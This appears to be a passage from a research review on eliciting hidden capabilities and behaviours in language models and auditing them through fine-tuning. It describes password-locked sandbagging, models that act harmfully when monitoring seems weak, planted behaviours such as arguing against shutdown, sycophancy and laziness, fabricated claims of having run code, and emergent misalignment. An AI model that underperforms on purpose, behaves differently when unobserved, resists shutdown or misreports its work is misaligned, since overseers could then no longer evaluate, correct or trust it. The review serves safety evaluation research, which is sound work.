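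The result for steering has since changed. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount of some pattern to the model's internal activity. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, instead set the pattern to the strength it has when the same model answers honestly. This worked as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions for eleven password-locked models, and finding the pattern took only two to five pairs of honest and underperforming responses. The method also worked on a model trained with reinforcement learning to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test. Results on programming varied between models, and the method failed on circuit-broken models.

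This kind of steering takes few resources, but an evaluator needs at least a few honest responses from the model. With a password-locked model, that means having the password or another way to get honest responses. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from another source doesn't require them.

### Unlocking abilities that were not in the training

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested what happens when an evaluator has demonstrations for only some of a model's hidden abilities. They split the mathematics problems by subject and by difficulty, and the MMLU questions by field. They also locked one model on both programming and mathematics. In each case they fine-tuned the model on 512 demonstrations from one domain and tested it on the others.

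Training on one part of mathematics unlocked ability in the rest as fully as training on all of it. Training on one field of MMLU also unlocked ability in other fields, and training on either programming or mathematics unlocked ability in the other. These effects were usually about as strong as those of training on everything, although on MMLU they varied by field.

Training on one domain may have unlocked the others because all the domains shared a password. To test this, the researchers trained more models with a separate password for each domain. These models learned to give the weak answer when the prompt contained the password for the wrong domain. Training on one domain still unlocked the others about as well as before, even with only a few demonstrations. This evidence is a little weaker because separate passwords locked the models less effectively. Compared with the shared-password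 models, these models did better without the password and worse with it, especially where domains were hard to tell apart, such as difficulty levels in mathematics.

The locking also spread to a domain the researchers had left out of it. The model underperformed there, and demonstrations from that domain did not unlock the model any faster.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model represents "the right answer" in general more readily than "the right answer in biology", even after training that tries to separate the two. Le and colleagues' steering experiments support this. The pattern they found depended on how an ability was hidden and hardly on which ability it was. A pattern measured on school science questions also brought out answers about hazardous subjects. But the pattern for models prompted to underperform did not work on models fine-tuned to underperform, or vice versa.

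For an evaluator who suspects sandbagging, this relaxes the need for a target considerably. If a model is holding back on many subjects in the same way, good demonstrations in one harmless subject may be enough to stop it, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess which dangerous subject is among the others. (In models without planted locks, training on one behaviour can have side effects on others as well, and these can be harmful.)

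Researchers still need a test for each ability, though. Greenblatt and colleagues could see that training had unlocked mathematics because they had a mathematics test. If the model had also hidden an ability they had no test for, the same training might have unlocked that too without anyone noticing. Every lock in the experiment also worked by making the model give worse answers, so training it to give good ones could undo them all at once. An ability that goes unseen because nobody has asked for it, as GPT-3's programming ability did until somebody typed in a docstring, is not locked in this way, because the model has not been underperforming at it.

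### How far locked models resemble real ones

Password locks may be unusually easy to remove. Researchers add them at the end of training, and some evidence suggests that fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes that further fine-tuning can reverse. In two of the four tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on a few of the weaker model's poor answers slightly raised its score, which suggests that almost any change to the model weakened the lock.

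Greenblatt and colleagues looked into this with models of 18 million parameters, small enough for them to train from scratch. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Without the password, the model was supposed to treat half of the 32 functions as doing nothing. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired it later by fine-tuning, but all of them unlocked with fairly few demonstrations.

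Other differences are harder to test. The researchers had trained most of their strong versions specifically to do the task well, so the good behaviour was probably easier to bring out than an ability that a model picked up incidentally during pretraining. They expect their results to be more informative about deliberate underperformance than about abilities that testers have failed to bring out. They also did not simulate a developer who makes a model resistant to fine-tuning. Bringing an ability out with a short fine-tuning run is good evidence that it was already there, but the experiments give no firm basis for concluding that an ability is missing when fine-tuning fails to bring it out.

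### Doing without correct answers

Sometimes an evaluator can state a task but has neither demonstrations nor a way to score answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes how the model can label its own training data in this case. The researchers used yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

The method looks for a set of labels that hang together. Take four claims: 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 5 = 13, 9 + 4 = 13 and 9 + 4 = 12. If the labels are true, false, true and false, a model that sees any three of them can confidently work out the fourth, because they all follow from the idea of correct addition. If the labels are true, false, false and true, no familiar idea connects them and the fourth is hard to predict. Labelling everything "true" would also be easy to predict, so the method adds a simple rule of logic: two different answers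 to the same sum cannot both be true. The score for a set of labels $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha\cdot P(D) - I(D)$$

$P(D)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives each label after seeing all the others, $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight.

There are too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so the search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

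The method was tested on Llama 3 models, where ordinary prompting was often no better than guessing. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

| Task | Model's own labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
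| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

The reference labels are correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they are paid workers' judgements. Five people who tried the blog task got about 60 percent right, so the model's own labels brought out an ability that human demonstrators could not have shown the model.

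The researchers at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment with a file that contained no correct answers. One of them also replicated the findings separately on a different model. To check whether the model was just tolerant of mistakes, they took correct labels and added the same number of errors at random. Those labels worked substantially worse. In a larger trial, Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used the labels to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

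These are strong cases of latent ability. The model received no answers from outside, so the knowledge behind the correct labels must have been its own.

The researchers also designed a task to make the method fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter model can certainly detect the word "sun" in a poem, but nothing in the question indicated that the word mattered. The method finds whichever concept the model most readily associates with the wording of the task, which the researchers call a "salient" concept. An evaluator can therefore leave out the answers but still has to ask the right question, and a failure does not show that the ability is absent.

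### Counting parameters

Another way to tell latent abilities from absent ones is to measure how much training has to change in the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers trained a small number of randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. They measured how much of the performance gap this recovered, where the gap is the difference between the model's score before training and its score after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. If full fine-tuning raised a model's score from 40 to 80 percent, recovering half of the gap would mean a score of 60 percent, and recovering 95 percent of it would mean a score of 78 percent. Across different tasks and model families, the share recovered followed an S-shaped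 logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with reinforcement learning. Each number they trained controlled the strength of a fixed random adjustment spread over many of the model's parameters. Training 13 such numbers raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, which is hardly enough to hold a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. On six mathematics tests, several of them much harder, training 196 numbers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 40.3 to 53.2, compared with 55.2 for full fine-tuning.

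The count depends heavily on the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers on worked solutions brought the same model only to 83 percent on GSM8K, and Morris and colleagues found that this approach needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match training with a reward. They explain that the model has to learn all the details of a written solution's wording, many of them irrelevant to getting the answer right, while a reward provides only the relevant information. Qwen models also needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. A small count is good evidence of a latent ability, but a large count may only reflect wordy examples. Evaluators can also use such limited training to test for a particular hidden behaviour they suspect.

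### Counting bits

The excess description length (EDL) of Donoway and colleagues measures the information in the training more directly. It adds up the model's loss on each training example minus its final test loss. Two invented cases each have 100 training examples and a final test loss of 0.2 bits. In the first, the ability is already in the model, and the loss is 2.0 bits on the first example, 0.3 on the second, and 0.2 on the rest, so the EDL is about 1.9 bits. In the second, the training has to teach the ability, and the loss falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.2 bits, so the EDL is about 90 bits.

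The total can mislead if training is too short. The next table shows what an evaluator would calculate for the same two cases after 10 examples and after all 100, using the model's test loss at each point.

| | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Latent ability: EDL in total | 1.9 bits | 1.9 bits |
| Latent ability: EDL per example | 0.19 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Taught ability: EDL in total | about 1 bit | about 90 bits |
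| Taught ability: EDL per example | about 0.1 bits | about 0.9 bits |

After 10 examples the taught ability has the lower total EDL, because the model has hardly learned anything and its loss is still around 1.8. Donoway and colleagues therefore look at how EDL changes with more data. For a latent ability, EDL per example falls from the start. For a taught one, it rises for a while as the model puts together pieces that are useful only in combination. A small total EDL points to a latent ability only if performance has also improved a lot, because EDL also stays near zero when there is nothing to learn, such as when someone shuffles the correct answers at random.

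Learning the expected format can make the results misleading. A model may quickly learn to write "The answer is" before a number, and this shows up as an early burst of learning even if the model cannot yet find the number. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

*Bits That Count* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports tests of the measure on several model families and on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When an ability was latent, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The two kinds of training also produced distinct patterns in the EDL, which controlled experiments linked to what the model already knew before training.

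Donoway and colleagues report that if researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, training on a task that had previously looked like teaching began to look like elicitation and took 10 to 100 times less information. They also report that training only a limited number of parameters fell behind full fine-tuning once it had to store more than about 1 bit per trained parameter when the model was learning something new, but at 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when the ability was latent.

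EDL depends on the training method and its settings as well as the model, so comparisons are fair only if the method and settings stay the same. So far, the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so an evaluator who can score answers but has no correct ones to train on cannot yet use it.

### Why someone has to know the task first

A single example can unlock an ability because the model already has it and only has to be shown that this is the one to use. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?" The replies "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct, and one demonstration may show which kind the user wants. Picking out an ability also takes little information, about 10 bits if there are a thousand to choose from and about 20 if there are a million.

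It seems to follow that the few bits are easy to supply only for someone who already knows the task, such as a person with one programming problem and its solution. A person who has never thought of asking a language model for a program cannot supply them, and choosing training examples at random would not help much. Random examples might push the model towards some ability, but without a test for that ability the person would probably never find out.

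The measurements have the same requirement. EDL needs questions with correct answers, and the parameter counts need scores from before and after training. An evaluator who has already decided to check for programming can use either to judge whether it is latent in a model, but neither will identify abilities the evaluator hasn't thought to check for.

This puts an evaluator at a disadvantage against someone who wants to misuse a model. The misuser only needs to know about one dangerous ability and have a few good demonstrations of it. An evaluator who wants to rule out such misuse needs test questions for every dangerous ability the model might have, including any that only the misuser has thought of.

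## Testing a guess about a hidden behaviour

An evaluator may suspect that a model has a certain behaviour without knowing what triggers it. For example, Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters expresses distress when its answers are repeatedly rejected, but asking it thousands of single questions would reveal little of this. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave the model number puzzles that had no solution and rejected every answer. In one reply, Gemma wrote, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." A language model acting as a judge used written criteria to rate Gemma's frustration from 0 to 10, and the average rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth. Over 70 percent of these eight-turn conversations showed strong distress, compared with under 1 percent for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

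Most language models can write a distressed message if a user asks for one, but Gemma has a propensity to do so unasked. Evaluators who audit a model for unwanted or undisclosed behaviour usually look for such propensities by trying many prompts. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a test that does not require finding a prompt that triggers the behaviour. They reason that if a model already shows a behaviour in some situations, a little training should make it show the behaviour everywhere, while a model without that tendency should need more training.

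### An earlier test of learning speed

Clymer, Juang and Field (2024), in *Poser*, had already used learning speed to look for hidden misbehaviour. They trained 18 models that always chose the harmless action in role-play scenarios, and 18 that chose a harmful one when they were unlikely to be caught, for example because monitoring was weak. Pairing each model of one kind with each of the other gave 324 pairs. The task was to identify the misbehaving model in each pair, using only prompts that both models answered the same way.

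One of their methods was to train both models to choose harmful actions in scenarios where they normally behaved well. They predicted that whichever model had learned faster after four training steps was already hiding misbehaviour. The prediction was right for 90 percent of pairs when they trained only a small module added to one layer, but for 63 percent when they trained all the parameters. Guessing would score 50 percent, and comparing how confident the two models were in their answers scored 64, so learning speed was more informative than that comparison only when the researchers restricted the training.

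The 90 percent figure is probably a little too high, because Clymer and colleagues chose the four-step cutoff after looking at the correct answers. The pairing also made the task easier, since a real auditor doesn't know that exactly one of two models is misbehaving. Another of their methods, adding random noise to the models' internal activity, identified 98 percent.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

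Kane and colleagues extended the idea from one-letter answers to ordinary written replies. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a suspected behaviour and collect a few hundred blatant examples of it, without the trigger.
2. Pick a random share of the trainable parameters, such as 5 percent, and freeze the rest.
3. Train the model on the examples, typically for 100 steps. Every few steps, have it answer new questions and let a judge model score how strongly the behaviour appears.
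4. Repeat this with other shares, and once with all the parameters.
5. Repeat everything with a control.

In the larger models, the trainable parameters belong to an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that training adjusts while the model's own stay fixed. The result for a share $p$ is the score at the end of training, divided by the score after training all the trainable parameters:

$$R_p = \frac{\text{score with share } p}{\text{score with all parameters}}$$

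Kane and colleagues call this ratio recovered elicitability. Dividing by the full-training score adjusts for some behaviours being harder to learn than others, no matter how many parameters the training can change.

One possible control is a comparable model that the evaluator believes does not have the behaviour. If it learns the behaviour as quickly as the model under test, the behaviour is easy to learn. Another possible control is a behaviour that the evaluator has no reason to suspect in the model under test. If the model learns this behaviour as quickly as the suspected one, it may learn everything quickly.

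The test works only for a middle range of shares. If the share is too small, neither the suspect model nor the control learns anything in 100 steps, and both score near zero. If it is too large, a few hundred blatant examples teach both models the behaviour. In the middle range, the training can strengthen an existing tendency but cannot create one.

This fits the finding in *Bits That Count* that bringing out an existing ability takes far less information than teaching a new one. But limited storage capacity can't be the whole explanation. Even 5 percent of the trainable parameters is millions of parameters in these models, and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training tens of thousands was enough to recover nearly all of a performance gap. The short training probably matters too. Each step changes a parameter only slightly, so a model with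 few trainable parameters cannot change much in 100 steps. Kane and colleagues did not test this explanation.

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) similarly reports that models trained to write insecure code misbehaved most on unrelated tasks when the adapter was of intermediate size. The paper suggests that a limit on parameters pushes training towards changing a model's general character instead of teaching it a skill.

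### Five planted behaviours

Kane and colleagues began with test models built from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Each had one planted behaviour:

- agreeing with a user's flawed reasoning
- leaving out an obvious danger
- arguing against shutting down an AI system
- recommending a quick reward over a clearly better long-term choice
- stopping partway through a list of tasks, which the researchers call laziness

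The trigger was always a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) indicating that nobody would review the replies. For example, a user who has not exercised for twelve years might mention running a first marathon next month and ask whether to book a hotel near the start. The model normally warned the user about the race, but with the trigger present it just recommended the hotel. Each test model had a control model, trained on the same kinds of prompts to behave well with or without the trigger.

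The researchers tried ten ways to get each model to reveal its behaviour, such as starting its reply with a confession for it to complete. None distinguished the test models from the controls. This is a weak comparison because the judge model counted only replies that admitted, described or explained the behaviour. An auditor who had asked an ordinary question with a system prompt about unreviewed replies would have seen the behaviour itself.

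Fine-tuning a limited share of the parameters did separate the test models from their controls. The researchers trained each pair on 450 examples of the planted behaviour, without the system prompt. When they trained 5 percent of the parameters, every test model showed its behaviour more strongly than its control. The difference was greatest at 3 to 10 percent for most behaviours, and at 10 to 50 percent for laziness.

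They then dropped the control models and trained each test model on all five behaviours in turn. With 5 percent of the parameters trained, four of the five models learned their own planted behaviour almost as fully as they did with all the parameters trained, but did not do so for the other behaviours. All five models struggled to learn laziness, including the one in which the researchers had planted it. Kane and colleagues suspect the format was responsible, since laziness means breaking off a list, while the other four behaviours appear in ordinary prose.

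An evaluator who had run only this comparison would have wrongly cleared the lazy model, which stood out clearly only at larger shares and when compared with a control model. A low score at one share is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour is absent, and an evaluator cannot know beforehand which share would reveal it.

### When the guess is slightly wrong

In a real audit, the examples will rarely match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues tested this case on seven models from AuditBench, a collection of test models that other researchers built from Qwen3-14B and trained not to confess. For each model, they wrote 200 examples of a behaviour related to the planted one, choosing behaviours the models rarely showed before the training.

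| Planted behaviour | Behaviour in the training examples |
|---|---|
| Scepticism about specific AI laws | Calling for rapid deployment of advanced AI and dismissing safety reviews |
| Refusing help that could harm animals | Pushing vegan substitutes on people who asked for meat dishes |
| Only favourable feedback for researchers at Anthropic | Endorsing everyday plans despite evidence against them |
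| Inventing references on AI safety | Adding a wrong author to a paper whose details the user supplied |
| Encouraging users to bond emotionally with the assistant | Claiming a personal bond with a user who asked for relationship advice |
| Defending the dignity of objects | Bringing up duties towards old laptops in recycling work |
| Faking solutions to impossible programming tasks | Recommending a forbidden answer archive for a puzzle |

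All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, and the difference was clearest when the researchers trained 10 to 20 percent of the adapter. An evaluator can therefore get a signal even if the guessed behaviour is only related to the hidden one.

However, the researchers knew each model's planted behaviour when they chose the examples. An evaluator without that knowledge might guess much less accurately, and Kane and colleagues say they don't know how close a guess has to be. They had also selected the seven models from thirteen candidates, using preregistered criteria. A model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. The six rejected models included one that flattered users, one that subtly favoured Russian interests and one that promoted itself. The result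 is therefore little evidence about faint behaviours like these, which may be where auditors need the most help.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues used Gemma's distress as a natural case. They had another model write 450 distressed replies to puzzles, then trained Gemma and two control models of similar size, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, on those replies. Gemma showed as much distress with 15 to 25 percent of the adapter trained as it did with all of it trained. With the same shares trained, the control models still showed less distress than they did after full training.

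The researchers also compared distress with two behaviours they had no reason to suspect in Gemma: answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. With 5 percent of the adapter trained, the ratio was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for the other two. Greek answers first appeared at 10 percent and mentions of birds at 15 percent.

The ratio of about 0.89 comes from dividing Gemma's distress score at that share, 35 out of 100, by its score after full training, 39. But Gemma already scored 15 before any training, so a model that had learned nothing would have had a ratio of 0.38. Subtracting the starting score from both numbers corrects for this and gives 20 divided by 24, or 0.83. The score was also unstable during full training. It peaked at 61 after 20 steps and then fell, and the uncorrected ratio against that peak would be only 0.57. Distress still stands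 out clearly from Greek and birds on any of these calculations, but the exact ratio depends on when training stops.

The last experiment checked the method against independent findings. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) had searched automatically for prompts that make models misbehave, and found some that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it had not. They found no prompt that made the model lash out at a user in anger in about a million attempts, and none that made it recommend hard drugs in about 920,000. If limited-parameter fine-tuning works as a test for hidden behaviours, the model should need fewer trained parameters to learn to claim falsely that it has run code than to learn either of the other two behaviours.

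Fabricated execution appeared with less training than anger or recommending drugs. Before training, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on all three behaviours, so a standard test would have shown no difference between them. With 5 percent of the adapter trained, the ratio was 0.64 for fabricated execution (95 percent confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for the other two. Anger first appeared at 10 percent, with a ratio of 0.24, and recommending drugs at 15 percent, with a ratio of 0.11.

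This experiment had control behaviours but no control model. Developers train models hard against abusing users and recommending drugs, and perhaps less hard against falsely claiming to have run code. Almost any model might therefore learn to make the false claims faster, whether or not it already tended to make them. The Gemma result is stronger evidence because it held up with both kinds of control.

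### What the test still needs

The method doesn't require an auditor to know what triggers a behaviour. None of the 450 distressed replies depended on a user repeatedly rejecting Gemma's answers, and none of the examples for the planted behaviours mentioned unreviewed replies. This can save a great deal of searching, and it also helps when the trigger is arbitrary. An auditor looking for excessive praise, for example, doesn't have to guess that a model reserves it for Anthropic's researchers.

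But the method does not reveal what triggers the behaviour. An auditor can learn from a high ratio that a model takes up a behaviour suspiciously easily, but not when or how often users would encounter it. A developer could reasonably ask for an example from the untrained model before accepting the finding. The auditor would then have to search for prompts after all, though with a specific behaviour to look for.

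The auditor still has to name the behaviour, collect examples of it and write criteria for the judge model. They also need suitable controls, and either access to the model's parameters or a fine-tuning service that can restrict training to chosen parameters. For password-locked models, the test models with hidden abilities, the examples didn't have to match the hidden ability as closely, because training on good answers in one subject often unlocked abilities in others.

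Nobody knows the method's error rates. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often it flags a behaviour that a model lacks or misses one that it has. They tried 18 behaviours and had good reason to expect a particular result for each. They also did not compare the method with other auditing techniques under realistic conditions.

### The cost of guessing widely

An auditor with no particular suspicion could try to make up for it by testing a very long list of guesses. Kane and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. Their 993 runs on the 8-billion-parameter test models took 290.8 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the processors used to train models. That is about 0.29 GPU-hours per run. Testing 1,000 candidate behaviours at seven parameter shares, on both the suspect model and a control model, would take 14,000 runs:

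$$1{,}000 \times 7 \times 2 \times 0.293 \approx 4{,}100 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

A hundred processors could finish that in under two days. Runs on Gemma took about one GPU-hour each, so the same list would take 14,000 GPU-hours, or about six days on a hundred processors. The largest models would need more GPU-hours.

Scoring adds to the cost. In the later experiments, the judge model scored 50 answers every ten steps, or 500 over a full run. At that rate, the whole list would require scoring seven million answers. Scoring only the end of each run would cut this to 700,000. At 450 examples per behaviour, the auditor would also need 450,000 training examples, but language models can write those, as they did for most of these experiments. A large developer could afford all of this, and could test a proportionally longer list with a bigger budget.

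A bigger budget does not ensure that the right behaviour is on the list. The experiments tested behaviours that somebody had already found or planted. Users had reported distress in Google's models before Soligo and colleagues studied it, and the prompt search had found fabricated code execution. That search also found a model answering in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. A person listing a thousand ways for an AI system to go wrong would probably include flattery and deception, but might well not think of answering in the wrong language. Another thousand guesses from the same person might only add variations on these.

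A longer list also produces more false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged 5 percent of absent behaviours (an invented figure), a list of 1,000 would produce about 50 false alarms. The auditor would have no trigger to check them with, so would have to search for prompts for each one.

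## When training on one behaviour brings out another

Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model in ways no auditor had thought to list. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, though the training data contained none of this. They called this emergent misalignment, using "emergent" to mean unplanned. If training can bring out behaviour its designers never described, evaluators might be able to use it to find such behaviour on purpose.

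### Emergent misalignment

The training data paired 6,000 requests for help with Python with replies that contained insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditional misalignment* that the users had not asked for insecure code and the replies did not warn them about it. The original study also had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intention mattered, because an assistant can write insecure code for a class without meaning any harm.

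Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in those subjects did not cause it. They asked each model 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

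Such answers are common but far from universal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave them at rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent, respectively, on questions outside the training subject. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the rate exceeded 40 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. These figures are hard to compare because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, a misalignment rate depends on the judge model, the cutoff for a bad answer and the choice of questions.

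### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues think that training on bad advice strengthens a character the model already knows. Pretraining text contains many villains and cynics, and a model imitating one is more likely to give bad advice. Training on such advice therefore also makes the model more likely to say other things the character would say. The researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern that is normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned without any further training, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar patterns in four openly available models. Strengthening a single pattern produced misalignment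 rates of up to 62 percent. They also traced the patterns to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the model is generalising from its training data in a predictable way. They measured how far the original model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts was from its activity on the training examples. The greater the distance, the less harmful the answers were after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. This figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the best-performing layer of each model. But the researchers also rewrote training examples in another format, for instance turning medical advice into code that returned the same advice, and misalignment fell by about half on average. When they simply told models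 to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers had no consistent link with distance, which they take as evidence that the training does not cause a wholesale change of character.

The two accounts may both be partly right, because a model could adopt a villainous character mainly in situations that resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues found this when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user who complained of boredom was on a fishing trip rather than a road trip. Another model was trained on one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3 percent when the instructions asked for answers formatted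 as Python code.

Some reported effects may have more superficial causes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately.

### Behavioural couplings

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created links between behaviours. They call two behaviours coupled if fine-tuning a model to show one also makes it show the other.

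The researchers began with what they call formation fine-tuning. They wrote 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and stories, about an invented character with two behaviours. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained a model to predict the words, as in pretraining. At this stage, the model saw no examples of how to answer a user. They then used behaviour fine-tuning, training the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two behaviours. Finally, they asked the model questions designed to reveal the other behaviour.

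After both formation fine-tuning and behaviour fine-tuning, the untargeted behaviour appeared in 23 to 93 percent of answers, depending on the character and which of two models was used. It appeared in 0 percent of answers after formation fine-tuning alone, and in 0 percent for a control model that had only the behaviour fine-tuning. One model was first trained on text about Ducky, a character who explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. When a second round of training taught the model to explain science like a rubber duck, it also began urging users to let their friendships go.

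Prompting had a similar effect when the researchers told a model that had been through formation fine-tuning to show the targeted behaviour, without mentioning the other. The same prompts left the untargeted behaviour at 0 percent in a model without formation fine-tuning. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Its last column shows what happened when the second round of training used a similar behaviour instead, such as a preference for cats or eagles rather than owls.

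| Character | Targeted behaviour | Untargeted behaviour | Untargeted behaviour after prompting | Untargeted behaviour after training on two similar behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 56% | 0% and 9% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 47% | 0% and 10% |
| Ducky | Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 45% | 0% and 4% |

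The last column suggests that the couplings are selective, although the evidence for Acaciawl is weaker than it looks. The researchers generated the Acaciawl documents from a description stating that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, so they may have taught the model this selectivity directly.

Couplings can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. No document mentioned both whisky and the rubber-duck style. After training on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 percent of its answers to questions designed to test for this behaviour.

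These results are the best argument for using fine-tuning for discovery. An evaluator who asked the Acaciawl model about its favourite tree after formation fine-tuning would have learned nothing, even though that was the right question. Training the model to like owls, or just telling it to, revealed its tree preference. But Hahm and colleagues planted every coupling, and they leave open whether similar ones form from the large, varied text used in real pretraining. If they do, their selectivity would make them hard to find, because nothing would show until an evaluator happened on the right kind of training.

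### Fine-tuning on varied data

An evaluator could respond to this by fine-tuning copies of a model on many different datasets and watching for surprises. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this idea in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, but they started from the behaviours. They chose eight, including resisting shutdown, threatening users and talking as if it were the nineteenth century, and searched for ordinary-looking datasets that would cause them.

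In one version of the search, a language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets. Another model turned each description into about 150 questions and answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B on each set. The descriptions that worked best while still producing innocent-looking data became the starting point for new variations. The researchers collected 6,575 datasets using this and three other methods. One consisted of everyday questions and answers about houseplants, puppies and packing. When the researchers asked the resulting model what year it was, one of its answers was "around 1892", though only 6 of its 81 answers showed any sign of the behaviour.

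They then extended the work to 18 behaviours, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each of 540 datasets, and tested every copy for all 18 behaviours. They counted a behaviour as a side effect only if it was more frequent than in the original model and its score was more than three standard deviations above the average for 40 models trained on ordinary data. They added the second condition because training on ordinary data alone increased some of the behaviours.

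Among the models that showed their intended behaviour, 96 percent also showed at least one of the others, and on average they showed four others. Chance cannot explain this. About 360 models each took 17 other tests, for a total of roughly 6,000. If scores after ordinary training followed a bell curve, the models would pass about 8 of those tests by luck. They passed about 1,400.

Three behaviours appeared in more than half of the models, whatever data they were fine-tuned on, and resisting shutdown was the most common. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions on these topics, whereas the original often gave a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Even excluding these three behaviours, 84 percent of the models had a side effect.

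Many surprises also failed to recur. When the researchers repeated the training, only 66 percent of the 540 datasets produced their intended behaviour again, so an evaluator would have to repeat any run with an interesting result. The search had selected these datasets for having a side effect, so datasets chosen just for variety would probably produce fewer side effects.

### The questions an observer needs

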